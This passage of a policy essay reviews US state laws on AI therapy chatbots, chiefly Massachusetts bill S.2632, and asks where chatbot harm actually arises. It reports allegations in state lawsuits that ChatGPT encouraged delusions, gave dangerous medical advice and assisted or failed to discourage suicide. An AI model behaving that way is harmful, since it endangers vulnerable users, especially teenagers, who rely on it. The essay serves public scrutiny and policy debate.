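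In 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont joined Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. Shumate and colleagues' sample, which ended 18 months earlier, had no relevant bills from Tennessee. In August 2026, California lawmakers were considering SB 903, which would ban advertising chatbots as therapy, according to Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*.

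Counts of these laws differ. Moen's (2026) *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a compilation on an app company's website, lists six states with laws on AI therapy. It includes Utah, whose law is not a ban, and omits Colorado and Maine. Moen left out laws that could not be read in an official text, which may explain the omissions.

### Massachusetts tries again

Massachusetts isn't on either list, but it has considered a similar law. In October 2025 the technology committee approved S.2632, a bill on AI in health care decisions that also covers health insurers. Pluribus News reported that the Massachusetts bill on therapy chatbots largely mirrors the Illinois law, and S.2632 fits that description. The bill would limit therapy to licensed professionals and bar them from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions. People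 and companies could be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) is drafted much more carefully than H.1974. It separates administrative work, such as billing, from "supplementary support", such as keeping therapy notes, and separates both from "therapeutic communication". A counselor who used AI to write up notes would need the client's written consent if the session was recorded or transcribed, and a click on general terms of use would not count as consent.

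The bill allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, but its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Read literally, it would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy. That can't be the intention, and H.1974, despite its faults, put psychiatrists first on its list.

S.2632 also exempts peer support, so Koko could perhaps have run its 2022 test under this bill too. It is unclear how the bill would treat a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist. The bill defines therapy to include any service provided to "improve an individual's mental health", but a company could argue that it provides a writing and search tool and that users choose the topics.

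S.2632 went next to the Committee on Health Care Financing. On 2 April 2026 that committee recommended that the bill pass and sent it to Senate Ways and Means, according to Legilist's *S 2632* (2025). A later Senate bill, S.3206, has many of the same definitions. Ruder's list, published on 10 November 2026, does not include Massachusetts.

### Harm outside the clinic

Cutler was right that the issue was coming. Within about three years of his interview, several states had decided that AI in therapy needed its own rules. Massachusetts was not ahead of them, although he had filed one of the earliest bills there.

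He was less accurate about where the harm would occur. Much of the reported harm involves people who talk to a chatbot with no professional present. When Virginia legislator Michelle Maldonado told Pluribus News why she was preparing a therapy bill modeled on the Illinois law, she cited suicides by teenagers who had used chatbots not designed for therapy.

The lawsuits against OpenAI are about the same kind of use. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific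 protections".

Even if every allegation is true, H.1974 would have made no difference to a teenager alone with ChatGPT. S.31's risk assessments might have made some difference, but the committee dropped them in S.2539. The Illinois approach may not help much either if developers avoid the word "therapy" and sell a product as a wellness tool or a companion, as Shumate and colleagues warned they could.

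The laws that best match the reported harm regulate companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states and says they require crisis referrals and disclosure that the user is talking to AI. Crisis requirements were rare until recently. Only 8 of the 143 bills in Shumate and colleagues' review required a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts.

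Obernolte's objection therefore holds up fairly well against H.1974. Cutler wrote rules before anyone agreed on the dangers, and he aimed them at the people least involved in the harm that states later reported. But if the attorneys general are right, waiting was harmful too, because people were hurt while most states had no rules for these chatbots. A legislator in January 2023 could have required every chatbot to identify itself as a machine and refer suicidal users to a crisis line, without knowing much about how therapists would use AI. Cutler's bill had a version of the first rule, but only for patients in licensed care, and it required nothing like crisis referrals.
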